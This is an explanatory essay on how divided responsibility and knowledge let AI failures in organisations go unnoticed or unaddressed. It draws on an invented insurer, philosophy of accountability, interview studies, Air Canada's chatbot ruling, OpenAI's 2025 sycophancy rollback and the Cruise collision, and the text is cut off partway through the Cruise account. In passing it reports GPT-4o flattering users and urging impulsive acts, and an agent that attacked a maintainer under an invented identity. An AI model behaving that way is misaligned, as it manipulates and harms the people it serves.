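# Diffuse responsibility and divided understanding of AI systems inside organisations

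## What divided responsibility and divided knowledge mean

Organisations that use artificial intelligence usually divide the work among several people. Some choose and buy a system, others connect it to the company's data, others work with it every day, and somebody has to answer for the results to customers, regulators or courts. This division is ordinary and mostly useful, but it can leave nobody with the duty to act when the system goes wrong, or nobody who fully understands what the system is doing.

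A deployed AI system is an AI model in use, by customers or inside the organisation, together with its instructions, data, tools and users. The same model can behave well in one system and badly in another because the instructions or the data differ. The organisation that makes a system available is its provider, and the organisation that uses it under its own authority is its deployer. One company can be both, for example when an AI developer's engineers write code with the company's own model.

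### An invented insurer

In a hypothetical example, an insurance company's purchasing department buys a claims assistant, a program that reads claims and accepts or rejects them. The IT department configures it, claims staff use it, and the risk department approves it. The insurer's policies require customers to report a loss within thirty days unless they have a good reason for the delay, such as a stay in hospital. The assistant handles late claims correctly for some months, but starts rejecting valid ones after the vendor updates the model.

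| Who | What they know | What their job requires |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's engineers | When the model changed and how it scores on their own tests, but nothing about the insurer's exception for late claims | Supplying a working product and announcing updates |
| Purchasing | The contract, including a clause that lets the vendor update the model at any time | Getting good terms and renewing on schedule |
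| IT | The assistant's instructions, data connections and version history | Keeping it running and secure |
| Claims staff | The exception for late claims, and the files that each of them happens to handle | Closing files within target times |
| Risk | How the old version performed in tests before launch | Approving the system before it goes into use |

Together, these people know every fact they would need to find the fault, but departments seldom share what they know with others that need it. The right-hand column also has a gap, because nobody's job includes checking the assistant's decisions after an update. A claims handler who became suspicious would have to pass the problem to someone with the authority to decide what to do about it, and the insurer has never told its staff who that is.

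### How each failure can occur without the other

At this insurer both failures occur together, but one can occur without the other. Suppose that an analyst brings a chart to a monthly meeting of all four departments. It shows that rejections of late claims tripled in the week of the update, and the analyst has a dozen files proving that the customers were in the right. Everyone at the meeting now has all the information. But the assistant keeps running, because purchasing regards the matter as a technical fault, IT regards it as a question of claims policy, the claims managers point to the people who approved the system, and the risk department finished its work at sign-off.

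In this version, no one at the insurer has responsibility for oversight, the duty to watch how a system behaves and to act when it goes wrong. Psychologists describe a related effect, diffusion of responsibility, in which each person's sense of duty weakens when others could act too. Experiments on bystanders have measured it. The gap at the insurer does not depend on that effect, because a manager might feel fully responsible for the problem and still have no authority to switch the assistant off.

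Suppose instead that the insurer has made its head of claims the system owner, the named person who answers for one AI system and can change or stop it. She would stop the assistant within the hour if she knew about the problem. But the vendor's notice of the update went to a purchasing mailbox, and each handler sees only one or two rejected late claims a month and takes them for ordinary refusals. Her own weekly figures show only total rejections, of which late claims are a small part, so she sees no reason to use her power to stop the system, even though it is her duty to act. Appointing an overseer, a person who reviews a system's outputs or actions with or without the power to stop it, would help her only if that person saw the late claims together.

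The remedies therefore differ. An insurer with the chart but no owner needs to give somebody a duty and the authority to carry it out, while an insurer with an owner but no chart needs to bring its facts together. In practice, divided responsibility tends to contribute to divided knowledge, because people with no duty towards a system have little reason to ask questions about it. Some authors use "responsibility vacuum" for a task or decision that no one has both the authority and the ability to handle, but others use the term differently.

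Both failures lie in how people divide responsibility and knowledge, whereas technical alignment means making a model pursue what its developers intend. A well-aligned model could still reject the late claims, because its developers had never heard of the insurer's exception.

### Causing harm, having a duty, answering and paying

The word "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility, and an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that many discussions of computing are based on his list. For the insurer, four questions need separate answers: who caused the harm, who had a duty to prevent it, who must answer for it, and who must pay.

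Whether someone caused harm depends on what happened, but whether they had a duty depends on their role. The wrongful rejections required both the vendor's update and the configuration that lets a rejection go out without a second reading. The vendor's engineers may have caused the harm without neglecting any duty, if their contract did not call for testing against the insurer's rules. An overseer who never opens the assistant's log has neglected a duty, even in a month when the assistant makes no mistakes.

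Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability, or answerability, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a superior. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential, but they need not be imposed. Transparency alone does not meet this definition. If an insurer posted its assistant's error rates on a website, no particular body would have to examine them. Accountability in this sense concerns past conduct, although people who expect questions later often behave differently beforehand.

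Legal liability concerns who compensates the victim. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) points out that a legal system can impose strict liability, which requires payment without proof of faulty behaviour. The insurer might therefore owe a customer money even if none of its employees did anything wrong. Conversely, a licence agreement can protect a vendor from paying for a harm that its engineers ought to explain.

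*Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists three conditions for moral blame that most accounts share: the person had a causal connection to the outcome, could consider the possible consequences, and was free to choose. Divided knowledge gives each person at the insurer an excuse under the second condition, because they can say they could not have known the consequences. Those who did know can still use the third condition and say that, with responsibility divided, they could not have stopped it.

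### Thompson's problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson observed that many officials contribute in many ways to the decisions of a modern state, which makes it difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. He called this the problem of many hands. The usual responses were to blame whoever was at the top or the whole organisation. Thompson thought that both distorted the idea of responsibility. He proposed asking whether each individual helped to cause the outcome, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

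Thompson returned to this test in *Designing Responsibility* (2017). Under the usual rule, a person causes an outcome if it would not have happened without that person's act or omission. In organisations this rule excuses too many people, because staff are often interchangeable and each can say that someone else would have done the same. Thompson replies that if this excuse works for one person, it works for all the others, and no one is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the result had no other act been sufficient to produce it. If either of two IT employees could have accepted the vendor's update, the one who did so is a cause, even if the other would have accepted it otherwise.

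Thompson holds that ignorance excuses a person only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive who did not foresee a particular mistake is still responsible if he or she should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. The insurer's head of risk could hardly have predicted trouble with late claims, but anyone in that post should know that vendors update their models and that an update can change a system's behaviour. Divided knowledge is therefore a weaker excuse than it seems, at least for people whose job requires them to ask.

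Even a careful application of this test leaves some harm unaccounted for, because, as Thompson concedes, the harm an organisation does often exceeds the sum of the individual faults behind it. Looking for the people who designed the faulty structure does not settle who is responsible either, since those who knew about a defect may have lacked the power to fix it, and those with the power may not have known. The insurer example involves both problems. Thompson proposes appointing specific people to monitor the organisation's structure and to make or recommend changes, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they fail. They need both independence and inside knowledge, which conflict because inside knowledge tends to come from long friendships with colleagues. Thompson also admits the irony that his remedy increases the number of people who share responsibility.

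Later writers have used the term more narrowly. Ibo van de Poel and his co-authors reserve it for cases in which the collective can reasonably bear moral responsibility for an outcome but none of the individuals can, according to a review of their book *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. In Thompson's 1980 account, by contrast, there are guilty individuals, but they are hard to identify. The insurer would probably fall outside the narrower definition, given what its head of risk ought to have known. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* also distinguishes a backward-looking problem, where something has gone wrong and nobody knows who is responsible, from a forward-looking one, where a task requires people to act together. The insurer has the forward-looking problem from the day of the update, but the backward-looking one only when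 somebody notices the harm.

A regulator or court that wants an explanation must decide whom to ask. Bovens describes four strategies, which are to hold the company itself to account, start with the chief executive and work down, pick any member to answer for the whole, or judge each person by their own contribution. He considers the last the most morally adequate. It is also the most demanding, because the regulator has to reconstruct who did what, and at the insurer even the staff could not say. Holding the company to account avoids that work but leaves open which of its people should have acted.

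### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended the problem to computing. She warned that societies that hand important tasks to computers would see more and more harms that no one answers for, and she named four barriers to accountability: many hands, bugs, blaming the computer, and ownership without liability. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, later re-examined all four for machine learning.

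The problem of many hands takes a particular form in software, where no single person makes all the development decisions, different teams write different parts of a program, the program depends on other programs, and the hardware can also fail. A standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, inadequate testing, bad interface design and poor follow-up of accident reports among the causes, and the investigators Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner found it hard to blame a single person. One operator testified that she had grown used to the machine's many cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. The machine did show her a warning, but the message didn't tell her what was wrong. Cooper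 and colleagues note that machine learning involves even more people, because developers often build on a pre-trained model that many others helped make.

Nissenbaum used "bugs" to mean errors of modelling, design and coding that people in the industry present as inevitable and so expect no blame for. Better debugging tools can make it negligent to leave in an error that was once unavoidable, while statistical models make more errors seem inevitable, because nobody expects them to be right every time. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94 per cent. If it performs as promised, its developers can describe every misclassification as expected, and if it does much worse, they can call the shortfall a bug. The insurer's vendor could say the same of any single rejected claim. The reply would have to be that these errors all fall on one group of customers,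 which an overall accuracy figure does not show.

People blame the computer most readily when it has taken over work that a responsible person used to do. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting, since the bullet is part of the cause but has no intentions. She worried that people who have found one explanation for an error tend to underestimate other people's part in it. A claims handler who tells a customer that "the system declined it" is stating a fact, but may well stop looking for the reason.

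Ownership without liability means that companies assert strong property rights in their software but disclaim responsibility for what it does, usually in the licence terms. Cooper and colleagues add that some vendors cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out, and that some manufacturers blame users for accidents. The insurer's vendor may keep the right to change the model at any time and accept no liability for the claims decisions that follow. The vendor would then have little financial reason to test an update, even though it is best placed to do so.

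The four barriers make it hard to explain a harm after it has been discovered. They have less to do with how it is discovered, and divided knowledge does its damage by delaying that discovery. The insurer's customers may go unpaid for months before anyone starts looking for an explanation. Bugs and blaming the computer also do some harm at this earlier stage, because each offers an explanation that ends the inquiry.

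Researchers disagree about whether better practice can remove the barriers. Cooper and colleagues believe it can weaken them, and point to work on algorithmic fairness. Many computer scientists traced discriminatory results to biased training data and developed methods to correct them, rather than dismissing them as bugs or as a natural property of the models. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, reply that some arrangements make accountability impossible for as long as they last, because nobody in them can be the accountable party. An AI system cannot fill that role, since no one can sue or imprison it. They based their framework on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and applied it to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent attacked a software maintainer under an invented human identity, and nobody could identify its operator.

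The interviews can show that professionals recognise such conditions. The claim that no effort could overcome them is conceptual and rests on the argument about what answering requires. It is persuasive for an agent whose operator can't be traced, but less so at the insurer, where every person in the table is identified and has a manager, and management could immediately assign one of them to check late claims.

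## How departments come to understand one system differently

An AI system passes through several departments on its way to daily use, and each knows something different about it, as at the invented insurer. Lawyers, for example, know the purpose the company has declared to customers or regulators, while front-line staff know what the system actually produces. At every handover, somebody writes down part of this knowledge, and the rest stays with the people who already have it.

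*Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) is a detailed early study of these handovers, from the year before ChatGPT's release. The researchers interviewed 45 practitioners at 28 organisations, from start-ups to large technology companies, about how data scientists and software engineers build products together. Where they could, they spoke separately to several people in the same organisation. They mapped which team was responsible for what and compared the answers with 61 earlier papers. About half of the interviewees worked mainly on machine learning, and the sample included few managers and no clients, so the findings are stronger on development than on purchasing. The table below adds the steps that follow when a company buys a finished product.

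| Handover | What the people handing over know | What they usually write down | What tends to get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data owners to developers | How staff recorded each item and what it means | Field names and a few definitions | Unwritten conventions, and notice of later changes |
| Product managers to developers | What the product is for and who will use it | An accuracy target and rules on data security | Which errors would do the most harm |
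| Developers to software engineers | What inputs the model expects and how they tested it | Code, often with little explanation | Assumptions about the inputs, and gaps in the tests |
| Vendor to purchasers and lawyers | How they built the product and what it depends on | A contract, a licence and a declared purpose | Risks that the vendor keeps confidential or has not noticed |
| IT to front-line staff | The current instructions, data connections and version | A user guide | The reasons for odd outputs, and notice of changes |
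| Front-line staff back to developers | Which outputs are wrong in practice | Individual complaints | Patterns across many cases |

Disputes over training data came up most often in the interviews. In most of the organisations, the people who built the model had not collected the data and did not fully understand it, and the documentation was almost never good enough to help. One participant worked with shared tables of up to 10,000 columns, and other teams kept adding more. Another wanted to spend a week or two with somebody who knew the data, because developers who misread a field then build on the mistake.

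A company that buys a finished system is even further from this knowledge. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a business may not know about risks that arose earlier in the supply chain. Suppliers may withhold what they know, probably for commercial reasons. They may not realise they have created a risk, or the risk may come from a combination of several suppliers' components and appear only in use. A better contract could make suppliers disclose more of what they know, but it wouldn't reveal risks that none of them knows about.

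### When a purpose becomes a target

Developers need something they can measure, so someone eventually turns a system's purpose into a number. Nahar and colleagues found that developers rarely received any requirement beyond accuracy and data security, and only two participants reported a requirement about fairness. In 13 of the 28 organisations, developers built the model before the product took shape around it, often starting with some data and a request to predict something accurately. Another 13 started from the product, but developers there were not always told the system's purpose either. One team could not decide which data to include because it never learned exactly what domain its model was for.

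Even the wording of a target can mislead. Data scientists may use "performance" to mean the accuracy of a model's predictions, while many software engineers use it to mean response time. An engineer who hears that performance has improved may therefore expect faster answers.

Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry*, studied the same gap in work on fairness, meaning whether a system treats some groups of people worse than others. They interviewed 17 practitioners and then held five workshops, with 23 participants from 17 companies in all. Participants reported that technical staff tended to judge a model by its outputs, without thinking about how customers would encounter them. Designers and product managers better understood customers' concerns but often did not know how to turn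 those concerns into tests.

Some participants tried to reduce these differences in understanding themselves. One product manager used regular team meetings to have engineers and product staff jointly review the model's false alarms and misses for each use. A data scientist in healthcare worked with user researchers on a glossary that explained fairness metrics through real situations. Others expressed their concerns as scores because engineers took numbers seriously, though one participant who did this admitted that it lost much of the nuance. After a company repeatedly rejected one team's fairness checklist, the team added the checklist's questions to a privacy form that every product group already had to complete.

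Employers rarely recognised this work. An engineer at a small consultancy wrote an introduction to fairness in their spare time, and the company later gave it to all new staff. When a designer scheduled another workshop, a data scientist asked whether they had not already done that. The researchers recruited people with experience of fairness work across departments, so such efforts are probably rarer in industry than in their sample. They did not measure whether the efforts made any system fairer.

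### Documents that stay behind

Documentation may never reach the people who need it, or may be of little use to them. One organisation in the study by Nahar and colleagues lost knowledge about a model, and even the model itself, when staff left. At another, the product and model teams had different assumptions about the inputs and found out only late in the project, after much back and forth. *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2023) describes machine-learning scientists who wrote documentation for one another rather than for everyone involved. It recommends documenting the whole system in terms that every role understands, with owners who approve the documents and track changes.

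Readers need enough background to use the documentation they receive. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed a student who was building software to detect cancer but had never seen the X-ray machine that produced the images. The student could not tell how factors such as differences in light might limit the data. Widder and Nafus argue that better documentation would not have solved this, because the student could not have interpreted it.

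Documentation has improved since then. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners, published up to August 2025. Before 2023, researchers often found no records of how companies had dealt with fairness, safety and similar concerns. More recent studies describe standard procedures, specialised staff and internal databases of user-reported failures. Some employers now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets.

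The same review lists remaining problems. Standards differ between teams, it is often unclear who owns a document, and models change too quickly for the documents to keep up. Many engineers have not been trained to explain test results to managers and compliance staff, who in turn struggle to turn policies into instructions for engineers. Several recent studies suggest that generative AI has widened this gap, partly because designers and policy staff find the models more opaque than earlier ones.

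It is hard to tell how much of the reported progress is real because most researchers interviewed different people in different years. Of the 161 studies reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two included controlled experiments. All the reviewers had written studies of the kind they were reviewing. One researcher, Vaast, however, returned in 2023 to the same 26 practitioners interviewed in 2020, and they saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. This is good evidence that attitudes changed, but it does not show that departments now know more about each other's systems.

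For *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose organisations used AI in their core business. Ten described silos, departments whose knowledge seldom reaches others that need it. Ten also said they had to take outside suppliers' compliance on blind faith. Compliance teams were often cut off from operations, while other departments saw compliance documents as a distraction and wanted someone else to write them. Bonuses often depended on goals such as certification, which gave employees a reason to write for auditors rather than colleagues.

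The 15 interviewees also disagreed about accountability along professional lines. Security and data specialists talked about weaknesses in the systems, whereas people in marketing and business development tended to see accountability as a matter for outside providers or the compliance department. The researchers recruited interviewees through their own professional networks and included no machine-learning engineers, so their figures are a poor guide to how common silos are, though the contrast between professions fits the earlier studies.

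Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, from Stanford University and the luxury group LVMH, studied a multinational with more than 50 largely independent business units in *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025). They used interviews, written answers and internal documents, and looked only at systems the company had developed itself. The group had issued a charter of AI principles, but units interpreted it in their own ways and the quality of their documentation varied widely. There was often no single route for passing a problem to someone with the authority to decide what to do about it. Units might deal with an incident themselves and never tell the rest of the group.

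Although the units are independent, this matters because the group had helped to develop over half of the AI systems they used. One unit could fix a fault while another kept using a version of the same system that still had it. The study does not document such a case. The researchers had no direct access to code or system data, and the company chose which uses of AI they assessed.

### Changes after sign-off

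Even a perfect handover describes a system only as it was on that day. In conventional software, a change usually arrives as a new version, which engineers can compare with the old one line by line and reverse if necessary. In *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, Iyer (2026) explains why AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with little or no approval from a person, can change without a new version to compare. A vendor may update the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, without announcing it. An employee can easily edit the instructions, a connected tool may start to work differently, and an agent may accumulate information that alters its later behaviour. Iyer cites measurements showing that the behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 drifted between March and June 2023, while users had no information about the updates.

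The invented insurer's trouble began with a vendor's update. An employee who edits an instruction creates a similar gap inside the company, for example with the lawyers who approved the old wording. In either case, the approval on file may refer to a version no longer in use. Several departments can then disagree about the system even though each accurately describes the version it has in mind.

Iyer's argument derives its conclusions from a model of how teams work, and depends on the premise that teams with AI agents lack named owners for such things as connected tools and links to other teams. Some evidence from real companies supports the argument, although it concerns older systems. Participants told Nahar and colleagues that other teams had changed data sources without warning. Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected telemetry (automatic records of how a product behaves in use), and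 the developers could not always see it. Iyer suggests that managers stop relying on a log of changes and use a tool that detects them, since nobody can log a change they have not heard about.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerns an airline whose chatbot and web page gave different versions of the same rule. Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website on 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on the same website that ruled out requests made after travel. Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. There is no evidence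 that the employee mentioned claiming it after travel.

Moffatt bought tickets at the regular price and applied for the reduction within a week. In February 2023, after a long exchange of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The representative pointed to the link and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. Moffatt and the airline still could not agree on a refund.

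Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

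The ruling establishes that the airline published two incompatible versions of a rule and was responsible for the wrong one, but it establishes very little about the airline's departments. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot, and the decision does not identify who was responsible for its replies, who maintained the web page or whether they knew of each other's work. Somebody may have given the chatbot an outdated rule or changed the page after approving the chatbot, or the chatbot may have generated the wording itself. The tribunal did not find that the chatbot invented the refund policy, although Iyer describes the policy that way.

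The email of February 2023 shows that at least one employee knew about the contradiction by then. The decision does not record whether anyone had noticed it earlier or whether anyone then corrected it. The decision is also a modest precedent. Business Law Today, a legal magazine, points out that it did not come from a court, and Rivers decided the case on written evidence alone.

### How much departments need to share

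It would be unreasonable to expect everyone to understand everything about a system. An airline's customer-service staff, for example, don't need to understand neural networks any more than they need to understand jet engines. Since the 1970s programmers have divided large programs into modules and hidden each module's details behind an interface, so that other teams can use it without knowing how it works. This lets people specialise and speeds up development. Widder and Nafus describe the evidence for modularity's benefits as mixed, but some of the research they cite found that modular software needs fewer repairs and is easier to fix.

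Widder and Nafus also found that the 27 people they interviewed readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but almost always regarded the harm as a problem for someone elsewhere in the chain. The interviewees, all but one of them men, were AI engineers and related staff from companies, universities and open-source projects. An engineer who built translation demonstrations out of existing components placed the final responsibility with the client who would deploy the service. A technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality products for defence clients was relieved that programme managers dealt with the users. A user-experience researcher said that ethics assessments were not his role, although he could see the value of having someone who talked to customers fill them in.

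These people were aware of harm, so more information alone might not have changed what they did. Widder and Nafus criticise ethics checklists for assuming that engineers can see and control a whole system, and want companies to build closer relationships between people who each know a part of it. They do not conclude that every engineer should foresee every misuse, so they partly agree with the defenders of specialisation.

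AI components, however, are harder to separate once combined than ordinary modules. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) compares them to ingredients blended into a soup, in contrast to Lego bricks, which keep their shape when joined. Once developers have combined several models and datasets, they may be unable to trace a behaviour to any one of them. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) adds that each company in a supply chain usually sees only some of the components, which makes it hard to audit effects that arise from their interaction. Poor records can also hide where a failure occurred and who could repair it, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025).

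Specialists can each do their job well and still miss a fault in the whole system. Several developers told Nahar and colleagues that their responsibility ended when they delivered a model they had tested for accuracy. In several organisations, the product team had no plan to test the complete system either. Because staff specialise, not everyone needs to be taught how the model works, but somebody still has to examine the parts together.

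Jafari Meimandi and colleagues propose that large organisations should put "visibility over control". Headquarters would know where each unit uses AI, how the unit evaluates it and who does the evaluating, while the units would keep most decisions about their own systems. The researchers have not tested whether this prevents failures. Still, their proposal and the losses at each handover point to a fairly short record for every system, which all the departments involved could read. It would need to cover:

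- what the system is for, which rules it must follow and which errors would do the most harm;
- which versions of the model, instructions and data are in use, and when each last changed;
- what people have tested, on which version, and what they have left untested;
- which faults front-line staff have seen;
- who owns the system, and whom to tell about a problem.

The organisation would also need to assign someone to keep the record up to date, because practitioners often report that nobody clearly owns such documents. At Air Canada, whoever looked after the bereavement policy would have needed to know that the chatbot was answering questions about it, and to compare the chatbot's answers with the web page whenever either changed. They would not have needed to understand how the chatbot produced its answers.

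## Why separate pieces of knowledge are not put together

When several departments each know something different about an AI system, bringing their people together is often not enough to combine that knowledge. Experiments since the 1980s show that people in a meeting tend to discuss what they all know already, and a fact that only one of them knows may never come up.

In what psychologists call a hidden profile, the facts everybody knows favour one option, but all the facts together favour another. Suppose three people from the invented insurer meet to decide whether to pause the claims assistant. All three know four reasons to keep it running: it is fast, it saves money, it passed its tests before launch, and its total number of rejections looks normal. They also all know one reason to pause it, a customer's complaint about a rejected late claim. Each of them knows two more reasons to pause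 it that the others have not heard.

| Who | Reasons to keep it running | Reasons to pause it | What they prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing manager | The four that everyone knows | The complaint; the vendor has changed the model; the contract does not make the vendor test it against the insurer's rules | Keep it, by 4 to 3 |
| Claims handler | The same four | The complaint; the assistant has refused two customers who were in hospital; it used to accept such claims | Keep it, by 4 to 3 |
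| Risk officer | The same four | The complaint; the tests covered only the old version; nobody has scheduled new ones | Keep it, by 4 to 3 |
| All three together | Four | Seven | Pause it, by 7 to 4 |

If every reason counts equally, all three start out preferring the same wrong option. They may then take their agreement to mean there is little to discuss.

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) describes an experiment on whether groups share facts that only some members have. In groups of four, 228 students at Miami University in Ohio chose between three fictional candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, B and C had four of each, and the other details were neutral. In some groups, every student read everything. In others, each student read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones,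 and did not see some of B's and C's bad points. The members of these groups still had every fact between them, and the researchers had warned all the students that others might have different information.

Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83 per cent chose A, compared with only 18 per cent of the 38 groups with divided information. Where the divided information favoured B, discussion raised the share of students who mistakenly preferred B from 61 to 75 per cent. After the meeting, students in the groups with divided information remembered more of the winner's good points than before, but not significantly more of the bad points, although other members could have told them some.

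Stasser and Titus attribute the result to two biases. The first is that a fact is more likely to come up if several people know it, because any of them can mention it. If each person at the insurer's meeting has a 40 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all three has a 78 per cent chance of coming up, compared with 40 per cent for a fact known to one. On average, roughly three reasons would come up on each side, although there are seven for pausing the assistant and four for keeping it. The second bias is that people more readily recall and mention facts that support what they already prefer, and all three prefer to keep the assistant.

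The researchers expected disagreement to bring out the case for A, the best candidate, so in some groups they arranged the information to make half the members lean towards B and half towards C. Of these groups, 12 per cent chose A, compared with 24 per cent of the groups whose information favoured B throughout, a difference small enough to be chance. All seven groups that chose A despite divided information included at least two members who had preferred A from the start, though seven groups are too few to prove much.

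### Vaughan on structural secrecy and normalised deviance

Unlike the group members in a hidden profile, the people in a large organisation who hold the relevant facts may never meet, and the person who decides may see only a summary of what each of them knows. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her book on why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 after engineers had raised concerns about the rubber seals in its booster rockets. The shuttle broke apart soon after launch, and all seven crew members died.

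Vaughan used the term structural secrecy for the way an organisation's structure keeps people from knowing things even when nobody is hiding them. Because of the division of labour, specialists see their own part of the work and often cannot judge anyone else's. Reports also get shorter as they move up the hierarchy, and doubts and odd details tend to drop out. This happened to the head of claims at the invented insurer, who received weekly totals that their designer had only been trying to keep short.

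Vaughan's other idea, the normalisation of deviance, concerns warning signs that people have seen. Engineers had found damage to the shuttle's seals after earlier flights. They analysed it and judged the risk acceptable, and the shuttle kept coming back safely, so damage that the design had never allowed for gradually came to look normal. In Vaughan's account, the people involved did not think they were breaking rules or gambling with lives. If an assistant wrongly refuses one or two customers a month, claims handlers could likewise come to regard those refusals as its usual error rate.

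### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

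*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes earlier signs. In March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who described incredible conversations with a chatbot that understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked a few senior colleagues to look into it. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but its pre-launch checks did not include a test for it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the checks either.

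The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI then ran its standard evaluations on the combined version, and the results generally looked good. In a trial with a small share of users, people preferred the new version's answers. Four employees told the newspaper that these users were also more likely to come back to it daily. The company also asked experienced staff to talk to the model and judge how it felt to use, an exercise it calls a "vibe check". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off.

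The two accounts differ on how specific that warning was. OpenAI writes that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more worried about the change in tone and style. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had said the version felt off. The newspaper describes the problem as over-the-top validation of users, and three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed the problem in more detail among themselves than in their formal feedback. The decision-makers would then have received a vaguer warning than the team could have given.

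OpenAI did receive a warning, however. It describes deciding whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and choosing to launch because users in the trial had liked it. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April something was clearly wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

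Neither account suggests that anyone inside the company chose to withhold the testers' doubts. The people who made the decision had heard those doubts, so this was not a simple hidden profile either.

The decision-makers gave the testers' impression less weight than the measurements. Participants in the earlier interview studies said engineers tended to do the same, so some participants turned their concerns into scores.

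Structural secrecy also contributed. Ratings and return visits reduce a conversation to a few numbers, and a user who enjoyed flattery can produce the same numbers as one who got useful help. The testers had read the conversations but had no numbers of their own to weigh against the trial results.

The evidence for normalised deviance is weaker. OpenAI restored a version from late March, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman wrote had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding. This shows that OpenAI knowingly went back to a flawed version, but not that its staff had come to see the flaw as normal.

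OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the trial results look good. The second promise addresses the April decision more directly, because a new test can only detect a problem that somebody has already thought of.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It had not detected that she was underneath, so it then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

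The law firm Quinn Emanuel later investigated what Cruise had told regulators. Its lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Cruise (2024) filed their report with the California Public Utilities Commission. The firm worked for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators, so the report is much better evidence of what happened inside the company than of what officials saw.

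The first evidence of the dragging reached Cruise in pieces. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved. He was told to bring his phone to the company instead of posting the pictures in the usual Slack channel, and he believed this was to protect the victim's privacy. The pictures were in the incident database by 2.23 a.m. A complete video from the car was ready at 2.14 a.m., but Cruise's system notified nobody until 6.28 a.m., when it had finished processing the rest of the car's data. Until then, employees were working with a 14-second video that ended before the dragging.

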